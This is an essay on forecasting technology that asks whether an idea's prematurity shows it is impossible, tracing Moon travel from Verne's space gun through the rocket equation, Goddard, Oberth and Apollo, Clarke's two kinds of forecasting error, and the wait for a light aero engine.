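# Too early or impossible? What steam engines, spaceflight and 1950s computing show about forecasting technology

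## The argument that an idea can be early without being wrong

An idea is premature if it is proposed before the knowledge, parts or money needed to realise it exist. Some premature ideas later became ordinary machines and others came to nothing, so a forecaster has to decide whether an idea's being early is evidence of whether it can be done. Travel to the Moon is a common test case, because people imagined it in the age of steam and achieved it in 1969.

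Jules Verne published *From the Earth to the Moon* in 1865, when the fastest ways to travel were by train and steamer. Its hero, Michel Ardan, tells a crowd in Florida that people have progressed from walking to carriages, stage-coaches and railways, and that the projectile comes next. He says they will one day reach the Moon and planets as easily as they now sail from Liverpool to New York, and he expects half the world to have visited the Moon within twenty years. That date was far too early, and his vehicle, a shell fired from an enormous gun, would not have worked. A heckler in the crowd objects that the recoil would smash the passenger to pieces at launch. Wordsworth Editions, a publisher of classic fiction, says Verne himself probably doubted that a gun could send people up. Ardan does plan to use rockets, but only to soften the landing. Still, his central claim that people could travel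 to the Moon was correct.

An early idea can be correct in the sense that it is feasible, meaning that physical law permits it and people could build it by some attainable means, whether or not those means exist yet. Moon travel was feasible in 1865 because gravity and the laws of motion were the same then as in 1969. Someone who used "possible" to mean "possible with the equipment we have" would have called it impossible, and would also have been right. A fair number of disputes about impossibility arise because people use "possible" in these different senses.

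### What one success can show

The argument from the Moon runs as follows:

1. In the age of steam, some people proposed travelling to the Moon.
2. The knowledge, parts and money for the journey did not exist, so the proposal was premature.
3. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, so the journey had been feasible all along.
4. At least one premature idea was therefore feasible.
5. If prematurity showed that an idea was infeasible, no premature idea could be feasible.
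6. Prematurity therefore does not show that an idea is infeasible.

This argument is valid, and it needs only one example because the claim it refutes is universal. For the same reason, it shows only that one reason for dismissing an idea is a bad one, which isn't a reason to accept the idea.

The Moon landing does not show that a new idea is also early and will eventually succeed, though people often draw that conclusion. It leaves open whether physical law permits the new idea, whether anyone will find the means to achieve it, and whether anyone will pay for it. To predict from precedent, a forecaster needs a reference class (the set of past cases to which the new one is compared) and its base rate (the share of those cases in which the predicted outcome occurred). One success supplies neither, and a list of successes is little better if people have forgotten the failures, an error known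 as survivorship bias.

By the 1850s, experts' past mistakes were already being used as a reason to dismiss doubts that proved correct. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on the steam engine, had supposedly told an audience in the mid-1830s that people might as well talk of a voyage to the Moon as of steaming directly between New York and Liverpool. In 1838 the steamship *Great Western* reached New York with coal to spare. Some years later the engineer John Ericsson proposed to drive ships with hot air, or "caloric", instead of steam, and scientific journals doubted that it would work. A newspaper passage that appears in Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* cited Lardner's mistake as evidence that men of science had been wrong about ships before and that their doubts need not discourage anyone. This time the doubters were right. Ericsson's ship sailed, but slowly, and its owners soon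 replaced the hot-air engines with steam engines.

Whether Verne was right also depends on how his idea is described. People did reach the Moon, but a gun did not send them there, and on that point the heckler had the better argument. The looser the description, the more easily later events fit it, and the less an engineer could have learned from it at the time.

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and early advocate of spaceflight, made a stronger claim than the six steps support. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, he held that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough". Even if that is true, it assumes the idea is theoretically possible, which is the point in dispute when an idea is new. The claim is also hard to test, because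 a believer can blame any failure on insufficient desire.

The comparison between steam, flight and space has no clear originator. Ardan's speech is one early version. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, asked readers of his book on rockets to remember that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible. The reviewer for *Nature* replied that such an analogy might mislead, and that in this case it did. He was wrong about rockets, but right that the aeroplane did not prove they would work. Three years later an Edmonton newspaper made the comparison with television, arguing that a rocket flight to the Moon now seemed less remote than television had a century earlier. Crooked Timber's *No planet but this one* (2018) denies that humans will ever settle space, and a reader predicts in the comments that the post will age about as well as Napoleon's views on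 steam power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the comparison to make the opposite point. He likens present AI to the early aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which aeroplanes never reached although they improved enormously.

### What long failure can show

People just as often make the opposite inference, that something cannot be done because people have tried for a long time and failed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, respond by comparing the search for a technology to crossing a foggy forest with many paths, some of which end at immovable boulders. A traveller who has found only blocked paths for decades has not shown that the forest is impassable, because one open path is enough. They argue that to prove a technology will never arrive, a critic has to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has thought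 of. They also caution optimists that a path that looks clear for as far as anyone can see may still end at a boulder, or may take much longer than the traveller has.

A law of physics can rule out whole classes of design without anyone having to try them, which a record of failures cannot do. An existence proof (a working example, natural or artificial) shows that a capability is possible even when every human attempt has failed. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, and Ardan jokes about learned Frenchmen who maintain that, mathematically, a bird cannot fly. Travel to the Moon had no existence proof in 1865.

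A long record of failure may still lower the odds that a technology is possible. How much it lowers them depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the failure would be if the technology were impossible than if it were only difficult.

Appearances in fiction are even weaker evidence. In *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that novelists depicted flight and Moon travel early. They conclude that science fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets", whose every idea must be false, and that a technology must be analyzed on its own terms.

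### Four reasons a machine may not exist

Both inferences go wrong because a machine can be missing for quite different reasons.

Physical law may forbid a technology. A perpetual-motion machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would contradict the conservation of energy, so better bearings or magnets cannot make it work.

An idea may be possible but lack an enabling technology, meaning an earlier invention needed to carry it out. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English friar, described a flying machine in which a seated man would beat the air with artificial wings, but nobody in his century had a light engine or a theory of lift.

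People may be able to build a technology but have no use for it, or not want to pay for it. Observational Epidemiology's *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025) describes the American scientist Samuel Langley's unmanned steam aeroplanes, which made several flights of over half a mile in 1896. They proved that mechanical flight was possible, but they were useless as transport, and steam turned out to be a dead end for aircraft.

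An idea may also be ready but untried. Forty Suns' *To The Stars* (2024) gives the example of wheels on luggage, which required no new technology. An invention's waiting time is the gap between when someone could first have built it and when someone did, and for the wheeled suitcase it lasted decades. The same post puts a Roman locomotive in this category, which is much less convincing. Roman smiths could not bore a large iron cylinder accurately enough to hold a working pressure of steam, so the locomotive belongs in the same category as Bacon's wings.

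Strictly, a machine is early only if it would work once a missing technology or the money became available. A perpetual-motion machine can never work, so it is not early. Its inventor can still call it early and cite the Moon landings as a precedent, and the precedent alone does not show that the claim is false.

It can be difficult to tell why an early idea was not realised, even long afterwards. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, designed a programmable mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s but never completed it. In the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, Clarke blames the precision engineering of the day, which would make the machine a case of missing technology. But the Science Museum in London has since built a working example of Babbage's simpler calculator, the Difference Engine, to tolerances that workshops of his time could have met.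 Babbage had also lost his backing. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised the government that the engine was "worthless". Lack of money may have been as much of an obstacle as lack of precision.

By 1853, according to a later account in The Spectator, Lardner was recasting his objection to Atlantic steamships, saying that he had never called them impossible and had meant only that they could not make a profit. A claim about cost needs different evidence from a claim about physics, and it can stop being true when a subsidy appears or coal gets cheaper. Arguments about present technology blur a similar distinction. One reader of *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, agrees with him that machines far beyond human ability are not imminent, but asks him to say openly whether he also thinks they are fundamentally impossible, like time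 travel.

### Premature discoveries

Scientific results can also be premature, though in another sense. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (Scientific American, 1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked what it means to call a discovery "ahead of its time". He wanted a test that didn't rely on the discovery having been ignored, because prematurity can't explain neglect if it is defined by neglect. Under his test, which Greenberg quotes in *A&O READING*, a discovery is premature if no "series of simple logical steps" connects its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning what scientists generally accept at the time. His example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA is the substance of heredity, which biologists were slow to appreciate.

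Avery already had his result, but it lacked a connection to the rest of biology. With a premature technology, nearly the reverse is true. Nobody has the machine, but the reasoning behind it may follow easily from accepted science. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, derived an equation for rocket motion and argued in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket away from the Earth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites this as a success for exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to analyze devices that cannot yet be made, and notes that 41 years passed before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI, a research group, also admits that it selected its examples to make the point. Tsiolkovsky's rocket was a premature technology, but under Stent's definition it was not a premature idea, because it could be connected to Newton's mechanics in a few steps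 that others could check. People still could not travel to the Moon in 1903, but they had a much better reason than Ardan did for thinking it was possible.

Stent's test does not separate true claims from false ones, since an unfounded report of telepathy would meet it as easily as Avery's experiment did. That makes sense of his suggestion, described in UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, that scientists act appropriately when they ignore premature hypotheses. If they can't connect a claim to anything they know, they have little to check it against. The advice applies poorly to premature machines, because an engineer can often check the physics long before anyone can supply the parts.

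### Clarke's two kinds of error

Clarke divided mistaken claims that something is impossible into two kinds, based on what the forecaster could have known. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but does not allow for vital ones that may still be undiscovered.

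Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve, in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who wrote at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flights. Newcomb thought it practically proved that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a person long distances through the air. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change this. Clarke remarks that Newcomb therefore had imagination. But he did not understand aerodynamics, even though George Cayley and others had already published the basic facts. Clarke judged the critics of rockets in the 1920s and 1930s the same way.

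Another astronomer, William Pickering, offered a calculation a few years after the first flights. The power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour takes

30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower,

and Pickering saw no hope, with the devices of the day, of racing a locomotive. This is an impossibility argument, a calculation or principle offered to show that something cannot be done, and its arithmetic is sound for the aeroplane he had in mind. On the same formula 400 miles an hour would take 30,000 horsepower. By the mid-1930s racing seaplanes exceeded that speed with about a tenth of the power, because designers had reduced the drag. Pickering had held fixed something that engineers could change.

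Clarke illustrated failures of imagination, in the chapter at Fabius Maximus, with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within a few decades, the spectroscope had revealed it by identifying elements from the light they give off. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom, ridiculed talk of harnessing its energy. He had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start, as uranium fission does. He died in 1937, and the first chain reaction came five years later. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though he had no mechanism to offer and his bombs burned for days.

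The two errors call for different remedies. Better calculation and wider reading would have corrected Newcomb, and Pickering needed to ask which of his figures could change. None of this would have helped Comte, because nobody had the facts he was missing. An appeal to undiscovered facts is therefore a poor defence of a new idea, since it protects every idea equally, including perpetual motion.

Clarke summed up his examples in what he called Clarke's Law, now usually known as Clarke's first law. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Clarke was partly joking (he defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty), but people quote the law as if someone had measured how often such scientists are wrong. He based it on a collection of mistakes. Testing it would also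 require counting the times scientists correctly called something impossible. Clarke gives no such count, although he himself treats perpetual motion as a fantasy. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would examine no more perpetual-motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

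## Spaceflight seen from the age of steam

An educated person in 1850 could have worked out how much energy it takes to leave the Earth. The calculation requires Newton's law of gravitation, the radius of the planet and the acceleration of falling objects, all of which astronomers had known for well over a century. Comparing the result with the energy in a fuel also requires the conversion factor between heat and mechanical work, which James Joule, a Manchester brewer and physicist, had measured in the 1840s.

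Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so a kilogram becomes easier to lift as it rises, and the total work is finite even if it never comes back. The total is gR joules, where g is the acceleration of gravity at the surface (9.81 m/s²) and R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km). An object thrown upwards escapes if its energy of motion is at least that large:

½v² = gR

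v = √(2gR) = √(2 × 9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 11,200 metres per second

This is the escape speed, 11.2 km/s or about 7 miles a second, which corresponds to about 63 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. Returning is also difficult, according to a book on spaceflight quoted in Arsov (2015). A body that falls to the Earth from a great distance arrives at the same 11.2 km/s, so a returning ship has to lose as much speed as it gained.

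A kilogram of good coal releases about 30 MJ when it burns in air, so two kilograms hold about enough energy for one kilogram to escape Earth's gravity. The best pumping engines of 1850 turned about a tenth of their heat into work, and at that efficiency the escape would take some twenty kilograms of coal. Energy was plentiful, but nobody had a machine that could transfer it to the load.

A vehicle that leaves the atmosphere must also carry oxygen to burn its fuel, which makes the comparison look much worse. Carbon and oxygen together give only about 9 MJ per kilogram of the mixture, and hydrogen and oxygen give about 16 MJ. Gunpowder, which contains its own oxygen, gives between 2 and 3 MJ. From these figures alone, a reader might have concluded that no fuel could carry even its own weight away from the Earth, and people were still reasoning this way in the 1930s.

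### The rocket equation

A rocket gets round the shortfall by leaving most of its fuel behind. The German engineer Walter Hohmann explained the principle in *Die Erreichbarkeit der Himmelskorper* (1925), whose title means "the attainability of the heavenly bodies". If a rocket at rest in empty space throws gas one way, the common centre of gravity of rocket and gas stays where it was, so the rocket must move the other way. From this, the relation between fuel and speed follows in a few steps:

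1. A rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of gas, Δm, at a speed c relative to itself.
2. The rocket gains as much momentum forwards as the gas carries backwards, so m × Δv = c × Δm.
3. The gain in speed is therefore Δv = c × Δm/m. One kilogram of gas at 3 km/s adds about 30 m/s to a 100 kg rocket, but about 300 m/s once the rocket has shrunk to 10 kg.
4. Adding up all the small gains, from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives v = c × ln(m₀/m₁), where ln is the natural logarithm.
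5. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio, m₀/m₁ = e^(v/c), where e is about 2.718.

This mathematics was already known by 1850. William Moore, who taught at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, had published equations for the motion of war rockets in the 1810s.

The speed a rocket needs appears in the exponent, divided by the speed of its exhaust, so small changes in either have large effects. Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, noted that making the exhaust five times faster reduces the required starting mass to its fifth root. A satellite just above the atmosphere moves at about 7.8 km/s, and a launcher typically loses another 1.6 km/s or so to gravity and air resistance on the way up. For a total of 9.4 km/s the equation gives:

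| Exhaust speed | Typical source | Take-off mass for each kg that reaches orbit | Share that must be propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | high-pressure steam | about 12,000 kg | 99.99% |
| 3 km/s | kerosene and liquid oxygen | 23 kg | 96% |
| 4.4 km/s | liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 8.5 kg | 88% |

Arthur C. Clarke did a similar calculation in his 1945 paper on communications satellites. In a forum post, *Numbers in the appendix of Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 classic paper*, MB2012 checks it and gets a mass ratio of 20.7 from an exhaust speed of 3.3 km/s and a final speed of 10 km/s, before allowing for gravity.

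A steam jet belongs in the top row. Steam at ten atmospheres and 180 °C releases about 0.4 MJ per kilogram as it expands to ordinary air pressure, which produces a jet of about 0.9 km/s. Above the atmosphere it could expand further and might reach 1.2 km/s. The mass ratio for orbit is then between 2,500 and 34,000, without counting the boiler, the furnace or the coal. No workshop could build a vessel that weighed a few thousandths of the water it held, let alone one that could also withstand a pressure of ten atmospheres.

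The exhaust of a hydrogen rocket is also steam. It leaves about four times faster than steam from a boiler because the gases burn inside the engine at around 3,000 °C, while a boiler has to pass its heat through metal walls that would soften well below that temperature. A better boiler would have raised the jet speed somewhat, but could not have matched the rocket's.

Even in the lower rows of the table, propellant leaves little room for anything else. At a ratio of 23, the tanks, engines and load together can make up only 4 per cent of the take-off mass. The remedy is to build the rocket in stages and drop each one when it is empty. Two stages with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s can each add 4.7 km/s at a ratio of 4.8. The overall ratio is still 4.8 × 4.8, or 23, but each stage can now be about a fifth structure and load, which engineers can manage.

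### From Verne's gun to Apollo

Verne's characters plan for a speed of 12,000 yards a second, or about 11 km/s, which is nearly right. But their cannon was only 900 feet long, as Launius notes in *Prelude to the Space Age*. A shell that reaches speed v in a barrel of length L has an average acceleration of v²/2L, or about 23,000 times gravity in this case. Keeping the acceleration to three times gravity would take a barrel about 2,100 km long.

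The gun remained popular for decades. In the 1936 film of H. G. Wells's *Things to Come*, a space gun launches the astronauts. According to Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket*, D. W. F. Mayer of the British Interplanetary Society calculated that this gun would press on a 120-pound passenger with a force of 435 tons.

Writers and inventors had already found other parts of the answer. In the seventeenth century, Cyrano de Bergerac had jokingly sent a hero to the Moon by rocket, after soldiers tied fireworks to his machine. The British inventor William Congreve had developed rockets into a serious weapon by the War of 1812. In 1869 the American writer Edward Everett Hale published a story about an artificial moon, built of brick to help sailors find their longitude. Launius calls it the first known proposal for a satellite. So by 1869 writers had the speed, a use for a satellite and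 the right kind of engine, but nobody had put them together. Liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, later used as rocket propellants, were not yet available either. Michael Faraday, the leading experimenter of the day, had tried and failed to liquefy both gases in the 1840s. Others succeeded with oxygen in 1877 and with hydrogen in 1898.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* that same year, though it was not published until 1903 (Tsiolkovsky, 1903). He first ruled out balloons and cannons as alternatives to rockets. To lift a one-kilogram instrument to 27 km, a balloon of ordinary size would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower, firing a shell to only 300 km, would make everything inside the shell weigh 1,001 times as much as usual. He then derived the rocket equation from the conservation of momentum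 and put numbers into it.

For those he needed an exhaust speed. He assumed that all the heat released when hydrogen and oxygen combine, 3,825 kilocalories per kilogram of water, became motion, which gives 5.7 km/s. At that speed, a rocket carrying three times its own mass in propellant would almost reach orbit, and one carrying six times its mass would almost escape. His exhaust speed was optimistic. Real hydrogen engines reach 4.4 km/s, so a rocket needs nearly twelve times its own mass in propellant to escape, even ignoring gravity losses.

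Tsiolkovsky also saw that a rocket wastes propellant holding itself up against gravity. If its engine pushes only as hard as gravity pulls, the rocket hovers until the tanks are empty and then falls "like a stone". He proposed gyroscopes for steering, and plates in the exhaust to stop the rocket from spinning.

He had no engine, no pumps and no money for experiments. He said the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had given it, and some of his facts were wrong. For example, he repeated a report that iron becomes far stronger at the temperature of liquid air, when in fact it becomes brittle. Hardly anyone read him. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the authorities seized the issue of the journal because another article in it was politically subversive.

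Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, knew nothing of this work. He wanted to send instruments higher than balloons could go, about 20 miles, and he started by measuring how well existing rockets performed. A ship's signal rocket expelled its gas at about 1,000 feet a second (0.3 km/s) and turned only 2 per cent of the powder's heat into motion. Goddard calculated that lifting one pound 232 miles with bundles of such rockets would take more mass than the Earth contains.

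He then fired smokeless powder in strong steel chambers with a smooth, tapered nozzle. The efficiency rose to 64 per cent and the exhaust speed to nearly 8,000 feet a second (2.4 km/s). He calculated that, with an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet a second, a rocket weighing 602 pounds at take-off could send one pound out of the Earth's gravity. At half that exhaust speed, the rocket would have to weigh 351,000 pounds, even if it started from a mountain 15,000 feet high. He suggested proving that a rocket could escape by hitting the dark face of the new Moon with flash powder. To find out how much powder would make a flash visible through a telescope, he set off tiny charges at night and watched them from more than two miles away.

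Goddard lacked a way to feed the engine. He planned to load cartridges one after another into a single chamber, as in a machine gun, and did not test the mechanism before publishing because he thought it would plainly work. In 1921 he turned to liquid propellants. On 16 March 1926, as NASA's *95 Years Ago* recounts, he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, burning gasoline with liquid oxygen, from a farm in Auburn, Massachusetts. It rose 41 feet, flew for 2.5 seconds and landed in a cabbage field. None of his later rockets went higher than about 9,000 feet.

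Hermann Oberth, a Transylvanian-born German, published *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* in 1923. The book was entirely theoretical, but it dealt with liquid propellants and human passengers from the start, and Launius describes it as covering almost every phase of rocket travel. Oberth stressed that a rocket can go faster than its own exhaust. Many people find this hard to believe, but it follows from the rocket equation whenever the mass ratio exceeds 2.718. After Oberth, the theory was largely in place, and the remaining work was engineering on a scale that no professor or club could afford.

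The German army could spend far more on rockets than the early pioneers could. Carter's *Rockets to the Moon* repeats Clarke's comparison of the $11,000 grant behind Goddard's pioneering work with the £35 million that Germany spent on its rocket base at Peenemünde, more than ten thousand times as much. The army wanted a weapon, as Oberth had foreseen. When a colleague asked him in 1929 whether anyone would need rockets to carry mail over 500 km, he answered that people would need them to carry dynamite that far.

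The result was the V-2, a 14-ton missile burning alcohol and liquid oxygen, which in 1944 became the first machine to reach space. Two years later, a captured V-2 launched from New Mexico climbed to 85 miles, according to a magazine article reproduced by Airplanes and Rockets. The missile was still far too slow to reach orbit, and it had only one stage.

Some experts thought no rocket could cross an ocean. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated in his head that such a rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, and let the House of Lords conclude that it was impracticable. His arithmetic was correct, and the V-2's successors met the requirement. According to Clarke's chapter at Fabius Maximus, a five-ton atomic bomb needed a rocket of about 200 tons. The United States put off long-range rockets for several years to wait for lighter bombs, while the Soviet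 Union built the big rocket. It was larger than the later bombs required, which made it well suited to launching satellites, and in October 1957 it put Sputnik into orbit.

By then the basic principles needed for a journey to the Moon were known. The United States still had to develop large hydrogen engines for the upper stages, computers small enough to fly, and ways for two spacecraft to meet in orbit, and Congress had to pay for it all. The Saturn V that launched Apollo 11 in July 1969 weighed about 2,800 tonnes, and only a capsule of about 5 tonnes returned to Earth.

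### The arguments that it could not be done

On 13 January 1920, two days after the Smithsonian Institution released Goddard's paper, *The New York Times* published an editorial that became famous for being wrong. Gruntman's *Robert H. Goddard Story* reprints much of it. The writer said that once the rocket had left the air, further explosions could not speed it up or keep it going, because it needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react". Verne had been right to have his travellers fire rockets near the Moon to change course, but the writer called this one of the novelist's few scientific slips.

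A rocket pushes against its own gas, so the derivation above does not involve air. The editorial's mistake was to suppose that a rocket pushes against the air, which is an easy mistake to make because a locomotive pushes against its rails and a steamship against the water. Goddard had already fired his steel chambers in a vacuum and measured their recoil, and the results were in the paper that the editorial mocked. A year later, *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Goddard, 1921) reported that the push was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 lifted off.

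The editorial writer did allow that a rocket might reach the Moon if it was going fast enough when it left the atmosphere, but this treated the rocket as a shell. Several other critics did the same. A Mr. Morrell, writing in the London *Graphic*, expected Goddard's rocket to burn up in the atmosphere. A shell would burn up because it is fastest at the muzzle, where the air is thickest. Goddard replied that his rocket would stay below 2,000 feet a second for the first twenty miles and reach its highest speeds where there was practically no air.

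T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science-fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, did not believe in spaceflight either. Carter says Sloane expected the acceleration to crush the pilot. It would crush anyone launched from a gun, but a rocket accelerating at three times gravity reaches escape speed in a little over six minutes. It was unclear whether people could withstand even that until the centrifuge tests of the 1950s, so Sloane's doubt was more reasonable than the others.

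In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemistry professor and popular science writer, used the energy comparison in a passage that Clarke quotes in the chapter at Fabius Maximus. Bickerton wrote that a gram moving at seven miles a second has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", has less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing to carry, and that the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

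His figures are fine. His error was to assume that the explosive has to escape along with the load. Put into the rocket equation, his own numbers give a different answer:

- Energy of nitroglycerine: 1,500 calories per gram, or about 6.3 MJ per kilogram.
- Exhaust speed if all of that becomes motion: √(2 × 6,300,000) ≈ 3,550 m/s.
- Mass ratio for escape: e^(11,200/3,550) ≈ 23.

On Bickerton's own figures, a take-off mass of 23 kg can send 1 kg away from the Earth for good, leaving out gravity losses, air resistance and the weight of the rocket itself. At the 64 per cent efficiency that Goddard had measured with smokeless powder, it takes about 52 kg. Clarke's rebuttal gave a figure of ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of load, plus the weight of the rocket. That covers only the bare energy requirement and is too low for a rocket, because the exhaust carries off more than half of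 the energy. Nitroglycerine would also be a dangerous propellant because it tends to explode all at once, whereas kerosene with liquid oxygen is safer and more energetic.

Bickerton was objecting to "shooting at the moon", so he may have had a gun in mind. His argument is slightly stronger for a gun, because the gas directly behind a shell must move as fast as the shell. But most of the powder in a gun never leaves the ground either.

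The argument kept circulating for years. A New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, said in 1935 that escape took just over 15,000 calories per unit of weight and that experts knew of no suitable propellant. In 1938 Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion caused a panic, and the news agency Science Service tried to calm the public by saying that no rocket could carry enough fuel to escape even from Mars. Escape from Mars takes a speed of about 5 km/s, which a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s can reach with a mass ratio of e^(5/3), or about 5.3.

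J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, made a more respectable argument in "Rocket Flight to the Moon", published in the *Philosophical Magazine* in January 1941. He opened with the Edmonton newspaper's comparison with television and set out to test it mathematically. He understood that rockets leave their fuel behind, but still concluded that a round trip would take a million tons at take-off for every pound of load, and he called the newspaper over-optimistic. Clarke checked the paper and found the mathematics faultless. He blamed Campbell's choice of a very wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

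Tsiolkovsky's treatment of gravity shows how large an error the second assumption can cause. A rocket climbing straight up keeps only a fraction 1 − g/p of the speed it would gain in empty space, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and p is the acceleration its engine would give it in empty space. Suppose the rocket must reach 3 km/s and its exhaust speed is also 3 km/s. If p is three times gravity, the rocket keeps two-thirds of its speed and needs a mass ratio of 4.5. If p is one and a half times gravity, it keeps one-third and needs a ratio of 20. The error multiplies through every later stage of the journey.

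Others had also estimated how large a spaceship would need to be. In 1938 the newspaper article *Rocket Ship Plans* reported that A. D. Ross, a physics professor in Perth, had described a 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin. The British Interplanetary Society's *The BIS Lunar Spaceship*, first published in January 1939, presented a design with six tiers of solid-fuel motors. The ship would have weighed 1,000 tons and carried a one-ton payload, including three astronauts. Shortly after the war, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* cited a calculation that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen just to get into space.

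| Estimate | Journey | Take-off mass for each unit of load |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard, 1919 | escape, one way | 602 |
| Ross, 1938 | to the Moon | 250 |
| British Interplanetary Society, 1939 | Moon and back | 1,000 |
| Campbell, 1941 | Moon and back | 2,000,000,000 |
| Time, after the war | into space, one way | about 80 |
| Clarke, 1962 | Moon and back | about 2,000 |
| Apollo 11, 1969 | Moon and back | about 570 |

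The journeys and the definitions of "load" differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but Campbell's is a clear outlier. Its mass ratio of two billion, with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, corresponds to a total speed change of 64 km/s. The Apollo route took about 18 km/s: 9.4 to reach orbit, 3.1 to set off for the Moon, and nearly 6 to enter lunar orbit, land, take off and start home. The atmosphere then slowed the spacecraft on its return. Because the mass ratio grows exponentially with the speed change, overstating the speed change by slightly less than threefold is enough to turn Clarke's one ton per pound into a million tons per pound.

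The same equation shows that optimists could also be wrong. With the best exhaust speed Goddard had measured for a solid powder, 2.4 km/s, the Society's ratio of 1,000 gives 16.6 km/s, which is not enough for a round trip even if the 2,000 or so motor casings weigh nothing. Air & Space Magazine calls the design "totally impractical". But the Society's members were closer to the truth than Campbell was, because they asked what kind of rocket could do the job, while he worked out what a poor one would require.

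### What steam supplied

People who studied steam engines worked out some of the science that spaceflight needed, though the engines themselves could not take anyone into space. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, grew largely out of the question of how much work an engine can get from its coal. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked it in 1824, and by the early 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had turned the answer into general laws. Rocket designers used these laws from the beginning. To explain how hot gas gives up its heat as it expands down a tube, Tsiolkovsky compared it with steam in a cylinder after the valve has closed. Goddard judged rockets as an engineer would judge a steam engine, by the share of heat that became motion, and boasted that his would be the most efficient heat engine ever devised.

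Rocketry borrowed the nozzle more directly from steam engineering. In the 1880s the Swedish engineer Gustaf de Laval, who wanted to drive a turbine with a jet of steam, found that a tube that narrows and then widens produces a much faster jet than a plain hole. The gas reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point, then expands and goes faster still as the tube widens. Goddard took the idea from de Laval's turbine. Better powder and stronger chambers also contributed to his improvement, but without such a nozzle much of the heat would have stayed in the gas.

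Even the V-2 missile used steam. Its engine burned propellants so quickly that it needed powerful pumps, and a small steam turbine drove them. The steam came from concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which breaks down into steam and oxygen when it meets a catalyst, so the turbine needed no boiler or fire.

Much of the other technology needed for spaceflight came from outside steam engineering. Liquid oxygen came from work on cold and compressed gases. The gyroscope, which Léon Foucault named in 1852, began as a way to demonstrate the rotation of the Earth. Radio and electronics grew out of the study of electricity. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to hasten a Moon flight would have gained little by building a faster locomotive. He could not have known that a turbine nozzle would matter, because de Laval, born in 1845, had not yet invented it. He could have used the physics of his day to find the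 escape speed, rule out launching from a gun and derive the rocket equation. He could also have seen from the equation that he needed an exhaust several times faster than steam could provide, but not how to produce one.

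## What early ideas wait for

The aeroplane is the usual example of an idea held back by a missing technology. It had to wait until about 1890 for a light enough engine, which is the reason most people give for the delay. After that, several inventors had engines light enough to fly, but their machines crashed or barely left the ground because nobody yet knew how to control an aeroplane in the air.

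### A light enough engine

George Cayley, a Yorkshire baronet, worked out the basic principles of fixed-wing flight in the years around 1800. Most earlier designers had copied birds, whose wings hold them up and push them along at the same time. Cayley separated the two jobs, using a fixed wing, tilted slightly upwards into the oncoming air, for lift and another device for the push. The aerospace engineer Culick credits him with inventing the aeroplane's conventional layout. Around 1850 Cayley built gliders that carried people a short way, but he never had an engine for them. Steam engines were far too heavy, and his experiments with hot air and gunpowder produced no usable engine.

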